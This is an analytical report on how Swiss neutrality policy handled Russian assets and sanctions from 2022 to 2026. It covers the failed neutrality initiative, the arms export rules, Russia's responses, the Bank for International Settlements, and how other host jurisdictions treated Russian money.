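In December 2025 EU leaders considered a European Commission proposal to use up to €210 billion of immobilised Russian funds to support a loan to Ukraine. Russia would have regained access to the funds only after paying reparations. The leaders could not agree, partly because Belgium feared the legal and financial risks, and instead promised Ukraine a €90 billion loan that did not use the Russian funds. Swissinfo's *Switzerland keeps tabs on EU's Russian funds debate* reports SECO's comment that any international solution had to respect the rule of law and preserve financial stability.

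In August 2026, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that former senior EU and US officials had proposed moving the frozen assets to a new depository. SECO's spokesman would not say whether Switzerland was taking part in any talks about the proposal. But when the Russian agency RIA Novosti asked about possible confiscation, he replied that Switzerland currently had no legal basis for confiscating lawfully acquired private assets or central bank assets (Колиниченко, 2026, *Швейцария признала отсутствие законных оснований для конфискации активов России*). Russian media, which had reason to welcome the statement, made it public, but it agrees with what Swiss officials had been saying since 2022.

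The legal barrier to confiscation could change more easily for the Russian central bank's reserves than for private property. To take lawfully acquired private property without compensation, Switzerland would have to change its constitution and disregard its international commitments. The main obstacle to taking the central bank's reserves is state immunity, and the Swiss government has said it wants to take part in international discussions about how far that immunity extends. A foreign state with property in Switzerland therefore depends heavily on a rule that other governments, including those it is in dispute with, are trying to change.

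## The neutrality debate in Switzerland, from 2022 to the votes of 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, Swiss politicians argued about whether to make the country's rules on sanctions harder to change or to work more closely with the West. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, tried to loosen neutrality, but his colleagues in government stopped him. Christoph Blocher, a billionaire and former leader of the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), tried to tighten it and lost a popular vote.

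### Cooperative neutrality and the report of October 2022

In April 2022 the foreign affairs committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, asked the government for a new report on neutrality. The committee wanted to know what limits the law set on matters such as arms deliveries and overflights, and how the government meant to use its freedom over sanctions. Cassis's ministry led the drafting. At the World Economic Forum in May, Cassis called his approach "cooperative neutrality". The Swiss think tank foraus (2022) proposed its own version, under which Switzerland should form its positions independently and cooperate in carrying them out.

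Cassis's draft envisaged closer cooperation with NATO and the EU, according to Knellwolf, Gafner and Reichen (2022), who quote from it. Cassis also wanted to amend the War Materiel Act, the statute on arms exports, so that other countries could pass Swiss-made weapons on to conflict zones. Özkan (2022) reported in *Schweiz überdenkt Neutralität* that the draft was already circulating in Bern in late August.

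The government rejected the new approach on 7 September. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council holds discussion on neutrality* (2022) states that the policy in place since the 1993 white paper remained valid and that the draft would have to change accordingly. Knellwolf and colleagues infer from party positions that Cassis never had a majority. The two Social Democrats in the seven-member government preferred "active neutrality", the concept of a former foreign minister from their party, and the two SVP ministers opposed any loosening. Some of Cassis's officials also thought it was a bad time for reform, because the war had no end in sight and Switzerland was about to join the UN Security Council for two years.

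In its final report, published on 26 October, the government kept to the practice of 1993, which it said left "sufficient scope" for the new situation (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council adopts report in response to postulate on neutrality*, 2022). Within eight months, Switzerland had adopted whole packages of EU sanctions against a state at war and confirmed that its neutrality policy had not changed. Because the same policy covered both leaving accounts open in 2014 and freezing them in 2022, it is of little help in predicting which Switzerland will do next.

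The historian Sacha Zala, one of the outside experts who advised on the report, thought the government's decision mattered less than the press believed. He told Knellwolf and colleagues that the Federal Council always decides anew how to interpret neutrality, and that Cassis's draft would not have changed this. The FDFA agrees that neutrality is "not set in stone".

The government had been much stricter in military matters. The Swiss Federal Council records that in March 2022 it banned military overflights by Russia and Ukraine, and by other states bringing weapons to either. It also turned down a NATO request to treat wounded Ukrainians. NATO had not distinguished soldiers from civilians and wanted the patients to go home afterwards, but a neutral state may not let soldiers it has treated return to the war. Switzerland later agreed to take civilians.

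### Why Switzerland would not let its arms go to Ukraine

The sharpest criticism from European governments concerned weapons that Switzerland had already sold. Germany wanted to give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft tank. Denmark wanted to send 22 Piranha III armoured vehicles that by then belonged to a private Danish company. The buyers had promised long before the war not to pass the equipment on without Swiss consent, and Switzerland refused in both cases.

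The refusal looked odd from a government that had just frozen Russian accounts. It followed from a chain of rules that does not apply to money:

1. Under the duty of equal treatment, any restriction on private arms exports must apply to both belligerents.
2. Switzerland restricts them by statute. Article 22a of the War Materiel Act bans exports to any country involved in an international armed conflict, so it covers Russia and Ukraine alike.
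3. Under Article 18, a government that buys Swiss arms has to sign a declaration that it will not re-export them without permission.
4. The Act does not specify how to judge requests for permission, so officials apply the same criteria as for direct exports.

Letting Germany pass on the ammunition would therefore have counted as an export to Ukraine, which the Act forbade. It would also have favoured one belligerent, since nobody intended to give Russia the same permission. The requirement of equal treatment does not cover finance, so freezing Russian accounts did not oblige Switzerland to freeze Ukrainian ones.

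The problem lay partly in Swiss law, because the War Materiel Act's ban goes further than neutrality requires. Cassis evidently thought an amendment could solve it. The government also worked around the problem where it could, letting Swiss companies supply parts to arms makers in 25 partner states even if the finished weapons might go to Ukraine, as long as Swiss parts made up no more than 50 per cent of the weapons' value. It argued that the law of neutrality has no rules on international supply chains. Germany still could not send Ukraine Swiss cartridges that it had owned for years.

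Military goods and money therefore carry different risks for a foreign owner. Denmark could not use its property as it wished because of a promise made in the original sale. No such fixed rule covers deposited money, and Switzerland can treat a depositor less favourably than the depositor's enemy.

### The text of the neutrality initiative

Blocher's side wanted a fixed rule for sanctions as well. Swissinfo traces the initiative to Pro Schweiz, an association founded in 2022 as the successor to a group that Blocher helped start in the 1980s. The Federal Chancellery completed its preliminary check of the text on 25 October 2022, the day before the government adopted its report. The organisers submitted 129,806 valid signatures in April 2024, enough to force a national vote.

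The initiative would have added an Article 54a to the constitution, with four paragraphs:

1. Switzerland is neutral, and its neutrality is perpetual and armed.
2. Switzerland joins no military or defence alliance. It may cooperate with one only if another state attacks it directly or is preparing to.
3. Switzerland takes no part in wars between other states and imposes no "non-military coercive measures" on states at war. The paragraph makes exceptions for obligations to the UN and for measures to prevent the circumvention of other states' sanctions.
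4. Switzerland uses its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts, and is available as a mediator.

The Swiss Federal Council reviewed the initiative line by line in its message to parliament, the *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»*, and found that much of the text described what Switzerland already did. The first paragraph would have turned neutrality from an instrument of foreign policy into one of its principles, but Switzerland could still have given it up. The government added that abandoning neutrality is already difficult, because good faith requires Switzerland to inform other states and not to abandon it abruptly just before or during a war, unless Switzerland itself is attacked. Most constitutional lawyers also think that abandoning neutrality would require a constitutional amendment. Switzerland's neutrality is therefore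 fairly secure, but this does not settle what it may do to a depositor while remaining neutral.

The second paragraph would have changed more. Switzerland already cannot join an alliance such as NATO, whose members must defend one another. The initiative would also have ruled out alliances without that duty and most cooperation in peacetime. The government's examples of such cooperation included NATO training against cyberattacks and the peacekeeping force in Kosovo, to which Switzerland has contributed since 1999.

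A depositor's protection would have depended on the initiative's third paragraph and its exceptions. The UN exception covers sanctions that the Security Council makes binding on all members. Even with the initiative in force, the Council could have ordered Switzerland to close an account, and Switzerland would have had to obey. Russia could have vetoed any such order against itself, but a small state without an ally among the five permanent members would have had no protection against one. The government doubted whether the exception also covered non-binding sanctions recommended by the UN General Assembly.

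The exception for preventing circumvention would have allowed measures like those Switzerland adopted over Crimea in 2014, which were much milder than a freeze. But the text set no upper limit on what counts as preventing circumvention.

The government also found it unclear whether Switzerland could still have sanctioned individuals, since the ban concerned measures against "belligerent states". On a narrow reading, the ban would have covered sanctions on the Russian central bank but not on a Russian oligarch. The government nevertheless assumed that the ban was meant to cover sanctions under the Embargo Act and would have prevented Switzerland from adopting measures like those of 2022.

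It was also unclear whether Switzerland would have had to lift sanctions already in force or only stop adopting new ones. The Indian Express writes that Switzerland would have had to lift those on Russia, but the government left the question open. It gave the example of Iran, on which Switzerland had imposed EU sanctions in peacetime. If Iran then went to war with Israel, Switzerland might have had to lift those sanctions because Iran had become a belligerent.

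The example shows that the initiative had a bigger weakness for depositors, since it would have limited sanctions only against states at war. Switzerland could still have frozen the assets of a state that was merely in a dispute with the EU, for instance over human rights or a nuclear programme. The strict text would have helped a depositor who feared a dispute with Switzerland's neighbours only if that dispute became a war.

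### The case for the initiative

Blocher's main argument was security. According to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*, he attributed two centuries of peace in Switzerland to permanent armed neutrality and complained that the country had been following it less and less. He said Russia now saw Switzerland as a party to the conflict. In 2022 he had already said that anyone who joined the sanctions was a party to the war (Ammann 2022, *Jahresrückblick 2022 Aussenpolitik*). Pro Schweiz added that Switzerland was giving up its neutrality "piece by piece", through both sanctions and closer ties with NATO. At the association's meeting in April 2026, Blocher praised the historical importance of integral neutrality (Bluewin 2026, *Pro Switzerland general meeting promotes neutrality initiative*).

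The history does not support him well. Many other neutral states could not stay out of the First World War. Switzerland also did not practise integral neutrality for the whole two centuries, as its sanctions on Italy in 1935 show.

The argument from predictability is much better. A government that decides on sanctions case by case cannot tell anyone in advance what it will do. With a constitutional ban, foreign states would know what to expect, and the government could tell allies who pressed it to join that it was not allowed to. Swiss ministers could not say this in February 2022, and they changed course within four days. Supporters also thought that a state that treated both sides equally would be more acceptable as a mediator.

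The government replied that the text raised so many questions of interpretation that it would create new uncertainty. The terms discussed above do raise such questions, but practice and court rulings would have settled some of them over time, which cannot happen under a policy of deciding each case afresh. The government had a stronger argument on security, which was that neutrality protects a country only if other states respect it, and that they are more likely to do so if they find it understandable and useful. Switzerland's neighbours were unlikely to find neutrality useful if it kept Switzerland out of their sanctions during a war in Europe.

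Volt Switzerland pointed out that the parties to a conflict choose their mediator and that a constitutional clause cannot make them choose Switzerland. Türkiye, a NATO member, has mediated, and the United States hosted the talks at Camp David and Dayton.

### The case against it

The government was mainly concerned with keeping its freedom of action. When the Security Council is deadlocked, as it was over Ukraine, a state that adopts only UN sanctions has none to adopt. Volt Switzerland concluded that the initiative would have let the Council, and therefore Russia and China through their vetoes, control Swiss sanctions. The government feared that Switzerland would become the only country in western Europe to stay out of EU sanctions on states at war, harming its reputation and economy. Volt also thought that the United States might threaten Swiss companies with secondary sanctions, which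 penalize foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party.

Supporters could reply that a neutral state should not rely on its neighbours' judgement of who broke the peace. They cited the exception for circumvention in response to the charge that Switzerland would become a haven for sanctioned money. They could also point to 2014, when the EU had accepted a similar Swiss policy.

The government did not think the policy of 2014 would work again, because EU sanctions had become so extensive that stopping people from evading them would be a "Herculean task". Switzerland would need rules almost as broad as the sanctions themselves, and the sanctioned state would probably not notice the difference. Switzerland could then end up with both sides against it. This objection is fair for trade, where goods can take many routes, but less convincing for bank accounts. A client who can withdraw his money will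 certainly notice the difference from a freeze, even if his government still complains.

When the Swiss Federal Council launched its campaign on 11 August 2026, it argued on defence that a country cannot start cooperating once a crisis has arrived. Markus Mäder, the state secretary for security policy, said that Switzerland needed to practise with partners so that it could defend itself alongside them in an extreme emergency. Simon Plüss of SECO warned that other European countries might stop buying Swiss arms. The SVP replied that closer ties with NATO made Switzerland's neutrality less believable.

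The government was also defending its own discretion. Its message to parliament said that rejecting the initiative would confirm Switzerland as a "reliable and predictable partner", since its foreign policy would not change course. The EU had reason to agree, because Switzerland had adopted nearly all its measures against Russia since 2022. Given that record, Russians with money in Zurich could expect Switzerland to apply EU sanctions to them too.

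### Parliament and the failed counter-proposal

Parliament could have put an alternative before the voters. The government advised against one because it would have suggested that the initiative's aims were at least partly right. In the summer of 2025 the Council of States rejected the initiative but still adopted a counter-proposal, which would have written perpetual and armed neutrality into the constitution without restricting sanctions.

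The National Council debated the initiative and the counter-proposal for about eight hours in March 2026. It rejected the initiative by 128 votes to 60 and the counter-proposal by 109 to 77, with two abstentions, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative*. Only the SVP wanted to recommend the initiative. Members of the Centre and Liberal Green groups joined it in supporting the counter-proposal, but it still failed, so the initiative went to the voters alone.

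The compromise would have entrenched the two features of Swiss neutrality that were least in doubt, but it would not have protected depositors, because the government could still have frozen their accounts. Politicians from several parties were willing to give the word "neutrality" more prominence, but few outside the SVP wanted neutrality to limit sanctions.

### How much Blocher spent

By the end of August, the supporters had declared CHF 3.84 million for the campaign, against CHF 1.67 million for their opponents. Most of the opponents' money, CHF 1.2 million, came from the business federation economiesuisse.

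Reports of Blocher's own contribution range from CHF 2 million to CHF 3 million. On 15 August, Cash's *Presse* relayed a newspaper count that put the supporters' total funding at CHF 5.54 million, about CHF 3 million of it from Blocher. Three days later, Steimer's *Zwei Millionen für die Kampagne* (2026) gave the lower figure. According to Watson's *So viel Geld wird für die Abstimmungen im September investiert*, the Federal Audit Office published figures on 28 August that put his contribution at just over CHF 2 million, Pro Schweiz's at CHF 1.3 million and the SVP's at CHF 50,000.

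The CHF 3 million figure and the later total of CHF 3.84 million cannot both be right. Adding the money from Pro Schweiz and the SVP to the CHF 3 million gives CHF 4.35 million, half a million more than the whole campaign had declared. World Radio Switzerland's *More vote funding for end of this month* widens the discrepancy by adding CHF 3 million from Blocher to the CHF 3.84 million. But it also reports the audit office's warning that provisional figures can include the same money twice when organisations share funds, so double counting is the most likely reason for the higher figure. Swissinfo's *Almost CHF8 million spent on September vote campaigns* supports the lower total, since it gives CHF 5.51 million for both sides together.

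The best figure for Blocher's contribution by late August is therefore a little over CHF 2 million. He had said he might add more before the vote, so his final total may have been higher.

### The vote of 27 September 2026

The money made little difference. A poll in June had put support at 34 per cent and opposition at 54 per cent. SVP voters overwhelmingly favoured the initiative, while supporters of every other major party opposed it (Bloomberg, *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows*, 2026). Blocher conceded defeat a week before the vote. He said the initiative had been hard to make popular from the start (Heimann, *Neutralitätsinitiative*, 2026).

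On 27 September, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the initiative. It needed a majority of both voters and cantons, and it lost in all 26 cantons. Turnout was 47.06 per cent, so about one eligible voter in seven voted for it. The FDFA quotes Cassis as saying that the result was "not a vote against neutrality".

Opinion surveys support him. In early 2022, 97 per cent of respondents to the annual security survey by the university ETH Zurich wanted to keep neutrality. The share fell to 89 per cent after the invasion and 85 per cent in January 2026. Volt Switzerland also cites polling in which 71 per cent considered the sanctions on Russia right and 64 per cent thought them compatible with neutrality. Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist at the University of Bern, likewise concluded before the vote that the Swiss like neutrality, approve of how the government applies it and want to keep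 the sanctions.

These surveys were taken before the vote, so they can only suggest why people voted as they did. Some voters may have cared more about defence than about sanctions. In the 2026 ETH survey, 54 per cent believed that neutrality kept Switzerland out of international conflicts, the lowest share ever, and a record 43 per cent thought that a European defence alliance would make the country safer.

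In the same survey, only half of respondents, another record low, wanted Switzerland to take sides politically in foreign conflicts. Many people who approved of sanctions on Russia must therefore have been reluctant to take sides elsewhere, so the result does not show support for sanctions in general. A depositor from another country might find the Swiss public more sympathetic, but the government would still make the decision.

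The SVP accepted its defeat and had no plans for another attempt. Its member of parliament Lukas Reimann said the party would have to act again if the government strayed from neutrality, for example by adopting tougher sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*. That threat may make the government more cautious, but it does not bind the government as a constitutional rule would. Swiss voters had rejected such a limit on sanctions, even with a large exception for the UN.

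### The vote on arms exports in November

Two months later, on 29 November 2026, voters approved an amendment to the War Materiel Act that eased the rules on arms exports. It won 54.3 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 48 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. Parliament had passed the amendment in December 2025, and left-wing parties and NGOs, including Amnesty International, had collected signatures to force a vote.

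Swiss companies may now supply 36 partner countries even when those countries are at war. The list includes all EU members, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Exports must still comply with international law and with neutrality, and must not give a belligerent a military advantage. The government can also waive the conditions for other countries in exceptional circumstances. Buyers no longer automatically have to promise not to re-export what they buy.

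Supporters said the arms industry needed the change because European customers feared that Switzerland would withhold ammunition and spare parts in a war. The export figures give this argument mixed support. Swiss arms exports had fallen for two years, but in 2025 they rose by 43 per cent to CHF 948 million, mainly because of deliveries to Germany. Opponents feared that Swiss weapons would end up in wars without any control. Existing controls had stopped Denmark, which asked for permission, but had not prevented this. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative news site, cites a Swiss newspaper's finding that Russia had received at least 110,000 Swiss precision cartridges since the invasion, although Switzerland had banned such exports in 2014.

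Direct arms exports to Ukraine remain illegal. The end of the sanctions-related restrictions in August 2026 did not change this, because the War Materiel Act contains its own ban and Ukraine is not among the 36 partners. SECO said that a country that buys Swiss arms without a re-export pledge may later be able to pass them on to Ukraine. Existing pledges remain valid, so Denmark would still need Swiss permission to send its 22 Piranhas to Ukraine.

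## How Russia, other depositors and other neutral states responded

On 7 March 2022, a week after Switzerland froze Russian accounts, the Russian government published a list of foreign states and territories that it accused of unfriendly actions. Interfax (2022), a Russian news agency, reported that the list named Switzerland, Singapore and every member of the EU, including neutral Austria and Ireland. Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister who signed the order, was by then under Swiss sanctions.

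The listing allowed Russian debtors to use roubles to pay creditors in listed states. Swissinfo noted that the arrangement reportedly applied to payments above 10 million roubles a month, then about CHF 72,000. A Swiss bank that had lent dollars to a Russian company might have to accept roubles, which were hard to move abroad.

Russia judged host states by how they treated Russian money. In July 2022 it added the Bahamas to its list of "unfriendly" states for banning all operations with the Russian central bank, the finance ministry and several Russian banks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia includes The Bahamas, Guernsey and The Isle of Man* (2022). Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had not adopted sanctions. Although Türkiye belongs to NATO, neither country appears in Schneider Group's *List of "unfriendly" foreign states and territories* (2022), which gives the position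 in October of that year.

### The refusal of August 2022

When two states break off relations, a third state, called a protecting power, can look after each one's interests in the other's country. Switzerland has often done this, and on 10 August 2022 it finished negotiating such a mandate with Ukraine. The details were secret, but Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* gives the main aim as consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia.

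Russia refused the next day. Ivan Nechayev, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" and could not act as an intermediary or representative, citing its adoption of Western sanctions as a reason (Cyprus Mail, *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine*, 2022). A protecting power needs the consent of both sides, so Switzerland's insistence that it was still neutral made no difference.

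Russia's refusal was a loss for Swiss diplomacy, and Guy Parmelin had warned of something like it in February. But it did Russia little harm, since the people who went without consular help were mostly Ukrainians. Russia also did not end all such arrangements with Switzerland, which kept the mandates it had held since 2009 to represent Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia.

### Russian delegations in Geneva

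For the next three years Russian officials treated Switzerland as unsuitable even as a venue for peace talks. In June 2024 Switzerland held a peace conference without Russia on the Bürgenstock, a mountain near Lucerne. In May 2025 the US envoy Keith Kellogg suggested Geneva for the next round of talks between Russia and Ukraine, but an unnamed source told TASS that "Geneva cannot be a venue now".

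In August 2025, Switzerland tried hard to change Russia's view of it. It agreed to give Vladimir Putin immunity if he came to Geneva to meet Volodymyr Zelensky, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Switzerland agrees to grant Putin immunity ahead of proposed Geneva summit* (2025). Switzerland did so even though it is a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. The meeting did not take place. Guy Mettan, a Swiss politician, told TASS that Moscow still regarded Switzerland as "unfriendly and biased", and that partly lifting the sanctions might have helped.

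Six months later, Russia attended talks in Geneva even though Switzerland had not lifted its sanctions. The Kremlin announced the round, according to The Moscow Times' *Next Round of Ukraine Talks Set for Next Week in Switzerland* (2026), and sent Putin's adviser Vladimir Medinsky to lead the delegation. The talks took place on 17 and 18 February 2026. Ford and Kapoor (2026) report in *Ukraine updates* that the second day lasted only two hours and that the Ukrainians called the talks difficult. Switzerland completed its adoption of the EU's 19th sanctions package the same month.

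The United States brokered the Geneva talks (The Moscow Times, *Russian and Ukrainian Delegations Meet in Geneva for Latest Round*, 2026), so Russia did not have to accept Switzerland as a mediator. The other rounds that year, two before Geneva and one on 10 and 11 November, were in Abu Dhabi, according to Fakti.bg's *Medinsky*. Before the November round, Putin publicly thanked the UAE for hosting (*The News International*). The talks had stopped after February, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so the long gap before the November round does not show that Geneva had failed as a venue.

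In mid-November Cassis offered Geneva as the venue for the next round of talks. A Swiss security adviser had already visited Kyiv and Moscow, but Fakti.bg's *Switzerland ready to host new talks on Ukraine* quotes Cassis as saying that nothing had been decided.

Volt Switzerland mentions an older view among scholars of mediation that a third country becomes acceptable as a host because it is impartial. Russia does not fit that view well, since in February 2026 it sent a delegation to Switzerland, which it had called partial for almost four years. It needed little from its host beyond letting the delegates enter, talk and leave, and they could walk out at any point with everything they had brought. If the Swiss had behaved badly, Russia would have found out within two days and could have gone back to Abu Dhabi.

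A depositor has to trust the host for years, including years when the two states quarrel, and cannot withdraw its assets once the host has frozen them. Russia's attendance in Geneva is therefore very weak evidence that it would trust Switzerland with assets again. The offer of immunity to Putin was credible because it covered one man on one visit, and Switzerland would have had to keep it for only a few days, with the world's press watching.

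### Moscow and the neutrality initiative

The neutrality initiative would have barred most sanctions on states at war. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, attacked the Swiss government's opposition to it at least three times in the two months before the vote. On 31 July 2026 she wrote that Swiss neutrality "bends exactly where it is convenient", and that it had bent towards Berlin in the 1940s and was now bending towards Kyiv and Brussels (Sputnik, *Swiss Neutrality Bends Where Convenient*, 2026). At a forum in Vladivostok a month later, she accused the Swiss authorities of running a propaganda campaign and joked that nobody can be neutral only at weekends, according to the Russian online newspaper Vek (2026).

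Her legal argument appears in a longer version of the July statement, which the Turkish state agency Anadolu (2026) published in Russian. She said that permanent neutrality under the Hague conventions cannot be flexible, and that Article 9 of Convention V obliges a neutral state to apply restrictions equally to both sides. She pointed out that Switzerland had copied its sanctions list from the EU, which arms and finances Ukraine.

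Article 9 does not cover frozen accounts, so the argument from it fails for them. Her complaint about the list is much stronger, since Switzerland does rely on the judgement of governments that support one side. But her historical argument weakens her case, because if Switzerland already favoured powerful states nearby in the 1940s, Russian depositors had little reason to expect anything else in 2022.

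News reports differ on how openly Moscow supported the initiative. The Straits Times writes that Moscow urged Swiss voters to back it. Three days before the vote, Sputnik Türkiye's *Zaharova* (2026) quoted Zakharova as saying only that Russia would see what the Swiss people had to say on Sunday, though her preference was obvious. About 70 per cent of voters rejected the initiative, and Russia's support is unlikely to have won over people who approved of the sanctions.

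### The Bank for International Settlements

Russia's central bank also lost access to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, the bank for central banks, although Swiss sanctions law may not bind the BIS. It has legal protection that commercial banks in Zurich lack. Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes the bank, its property and "all deposits and other funds entrusted to it" immune from expropriation, seizure, confiscation and "any other similar measures", in peace and in war. Article 5 places the bank's statutes above any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them.

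Switzerland cannot easily remove this protection. It agreed not to repeal or amend the charter in a 1930 convention, printed in BIS's *Basic Texts*. The charter's preamble allows changes only if Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan consent. If the bank and the Swiss government disagree about what the charter means, an international tribunal decides.

On 10 March 2022, six days after Switzerland banned transactions with the Russian central bank, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) suspended the Russian bank's access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable", according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022) quotes her as adding that the BIS "will not be an avenue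 for sanctions to be circumvented".

The BIS could do this without breaching its charter. Article 10 protects deposits against measures a state might impose on the bank, but it does not prevent the bank from refusing to serve a depositor. A lawyer could argue that a Swiss order to freeze a deposit at the BIS would be a "similar measure" and therefore invalid. The question did not arise in public because the BIS acted itself. The words "as applicable" leave open which sanctions it thought it had to follow.

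The charter gives depositors no remedy. Only the bank and the Swiss government can take a dispute to the tribunal under Article 11, and in March 2022 they had no dispute. The six governments whose consent Switzerland needs for any change to the charter were all on Russia's list of unfriendly states. They had negotiated the bank's immunity to protect it from Switzerland, so that immunity was of little use to Russia in a dispute with those governments.

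The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*. The request may have sped up the decision, but the BIS had strong reasons of its own. It needs dollars, euros, pounds and yen to do its work, and the authorities that issue them had all sanctioned the Russian central bank. The United States had shown during the Second World War that it could block the BIS's money in New York.

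It is unclear how much money was at stake. The Russian central bank's statements indicated that the BIS might hold some of Russia's reserves, but in February 2022 Central Banking could not confirm that the BIS held any (*Some Eurosystem central banks hold Bank of Russia assets, ECB says*).

The suspension has lasted more than four years. A footnote in the BIS's *Members of the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics* still recorded it in April 2026. In August the BIS listed the Russian central bank among the 63 members with votes at its general meetings, although the suspension keeps it out of meetings. Its position as a shareholder resembles that of an owner whose assets are frozen, and such a position can last a long time. The study *Seizing Central Bank Assets* notes that the United States and the EU froze the Syrian central bank's assets in 2011 and 2012 and kept them frozen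 for more than a decade.

### Did other clients take their money out?

The freeze on Russian assets could make rich clients from other countries worry about their own Swiss accounts, and a businessman in Shanghai had more reason to worry than one in Oslo. It is hard to tell whether many acted on that worry, because Swiss banks went through several larger upheavals in the same years.

The largest was the collapse of Credit Suisse, then the country's second-biggest bank. Clients who feared it would fail withdrew more than CHF 100 billion in the last quarter of 2022, and UBS took it over in March 2023 in a rescue arranged by the government. Many of these clients must have moved to another bank in Switzerland, which would count as an outflow for Credit Suisse but not for the country.

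The Swiss National Bank also raised its main rate from −0.75 per cent to 1.75 per cent between June 2022 and June 2023, and dollar rates rose much further. Clients who had left cash in accounts that earned nothing now had a reason to buy bonds or repay loans. Either would reduce a bank's deposits, even if the client had no complaint about Swiss neutrality.

Growth in Asia complicates comparisons of financial centres. New fortunes in China and South-East Asia tend to go to Hong Kong and Singapore, which are closer and in convenient time zones. Switzerland's share of the world's offshore wealth can therefore fall even if nobody withdraws money. Whether the Swiss total rises or falls also depends on share prices and the currency used to measure it.

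Even the figures for Russians are hard to interpret. Listed Russians could not withdraw their money. The CHF 100,000 limit was likely to shrink the deposits of unlisted Russians living in Russia over time, even if none of them had lost confidence in Switzerland.

A fair test would compare clients from countries that might one day face EU sanctions with clients from countries that almost certainly will not. It would follow both groups at the same banks from early 2022, excluding Credit Suisse, and separate withdrawals from changes in market value. If fear of sanctions mattered, the first group should have started leaving in the spring of 2022, well before the run on Credit Suisse. National totals for foreign wealth combine these clients, so they cannot show whether the freeze drove foreign clients away or discouraged some from coming.

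Some worried clients may also have stayed because they had nowhere clearly safer to go.

### What other hosts did with Russian money

Five other jurisdictions that a Russian depositor might have considered in 2022 took different positions. Only Austria and Ireland are neutral in the usual sense. Singapore and the UAE avoid taking sides between great powers but are not permanently neutral in law.

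| Host | Legal basis | Russian money after February 2022 | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | EU regulations, which apply directly | Frozen for people on the EU list; new deposits capped for other Russians | EU law, and the US Treasury |
| Ireland | EU regulations, which apply directly | As in Austria | EU law |
| Singapore | Its own financial and export rules of March 2022 | Assets of four Russian banks frozen; no list of sanctioned oligarchs | Mostly its own fears as a small state |
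| UAE | UN sanctions only, so none on Russia | No general freeze; large inflows | The US and its allies |
| Türkiye | UN sanctions only, so none on Russia | No general freeze; some payment channels closed | The US Treasury |

Austria has had neutrality in its constitution since 1955, while Swiss voters declined to add a stricter form of neutrality to theirs. Austria's neutrality did not protect Russian depositors, because another article of its constitution allows the country to take part in EU economic sanctions. Irish neutrality is mainly a government policy of staying out of military alliances. Unlike Switzerland, both countries vote on EU sanctions, which require unanimity, so either could in theory have blocked them.

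In December 2023 Austria used its vote to hold up the EU's twelfth sanctions package until Ukraine suspended the Vienna-based Raiffeisen Bank International from its blacklist of companies accused of sponsoring the war. Raiffeisen had a large and profitable subsidiary in Russia and could not get the profits out.

Raiffeisen then faced the threat of US secondary sanctions. It had planned to recover some of its trapped money by buying shares in the Austrian construction company Strabag that were linked to the sanctioned Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska. In May 2024 it gave up the plan under pressure from the US Treasury, which could have cut it off from the dollar. In January 2025 a Russian court ordered its subsidiary to pay about €2 billion to the Russian company that had held the shares. American and Russian actions thus both hurt Raiffeisen, although Austria had no say in American sanctions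 and had adopted the European ones along with the other EU members.

Singapore's decision is the closest to Switzerland's, because no treaty or union obliged it to act. On 5 March 2022 it froze the assets of four Russian banks in the country, barred its financial institutions from helping the Russian state and central bank raise money, and restricted exports of electronics and military goods. Its ministers argued that a small country could not accept a larger country's invasion of a smaller neighbour. Unlike Switzerland, Singapore did not automatically cut off Russians sanctioned by the EU from their accounts, though its banks could still choose to close those accounts. Russia still put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries.

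The UAE and Türkiye kept their markets legally open to Russians. Russians moved money and companies to Dubai and bought property there, and Turkish firms increased their trade with Russia. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned that foreign banks risked sanctions if they expanded their links with Mir, the Russian payment card system. Within weeks five large Turkish banks had stopped accepting Mir cards, although the Turkish government had not changed its policy.

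The UAE gave way in a similar case. It had licensed a branch of MTS Bank, a Russian lender, in 2022. The United States and Britain sanctioned the bank in February 2023, and the Emirati central bank cancelled the licence about five weeks later.

In December 2023 an American executive order greatly broadened the threat. Any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry could lose its accounts in the United States, even if it did not know what the payments were for. Banks in both countries responded by delaying or refusing Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods, because they would not risk their access to the dollar for a small transfer fee. Volt Switzerland's warning about American secondary sanctions under a stricter Swiss neutrality was plausible for the same reason, since a constitutional ban on sanctions would have bound the Swiss government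 but UBS would still have needed dollars.

A Russian under EU sanctions lost access to his accounts in Austria and Ireland as soon as the EU listed him, and in Switzerland within days. In Singapore he could keep an account if his bank agreed, unless the account belonged to one of the four banks. Access lasted longest in the UAE and Türkiye, since neither joined the Western sanctions, but the Mir card channel closed after seven months and MTS Bank's branch after about a year. A depositor who chose Dubai also depended on the policy of one government, which faced few legal limits on what it could do to him later.

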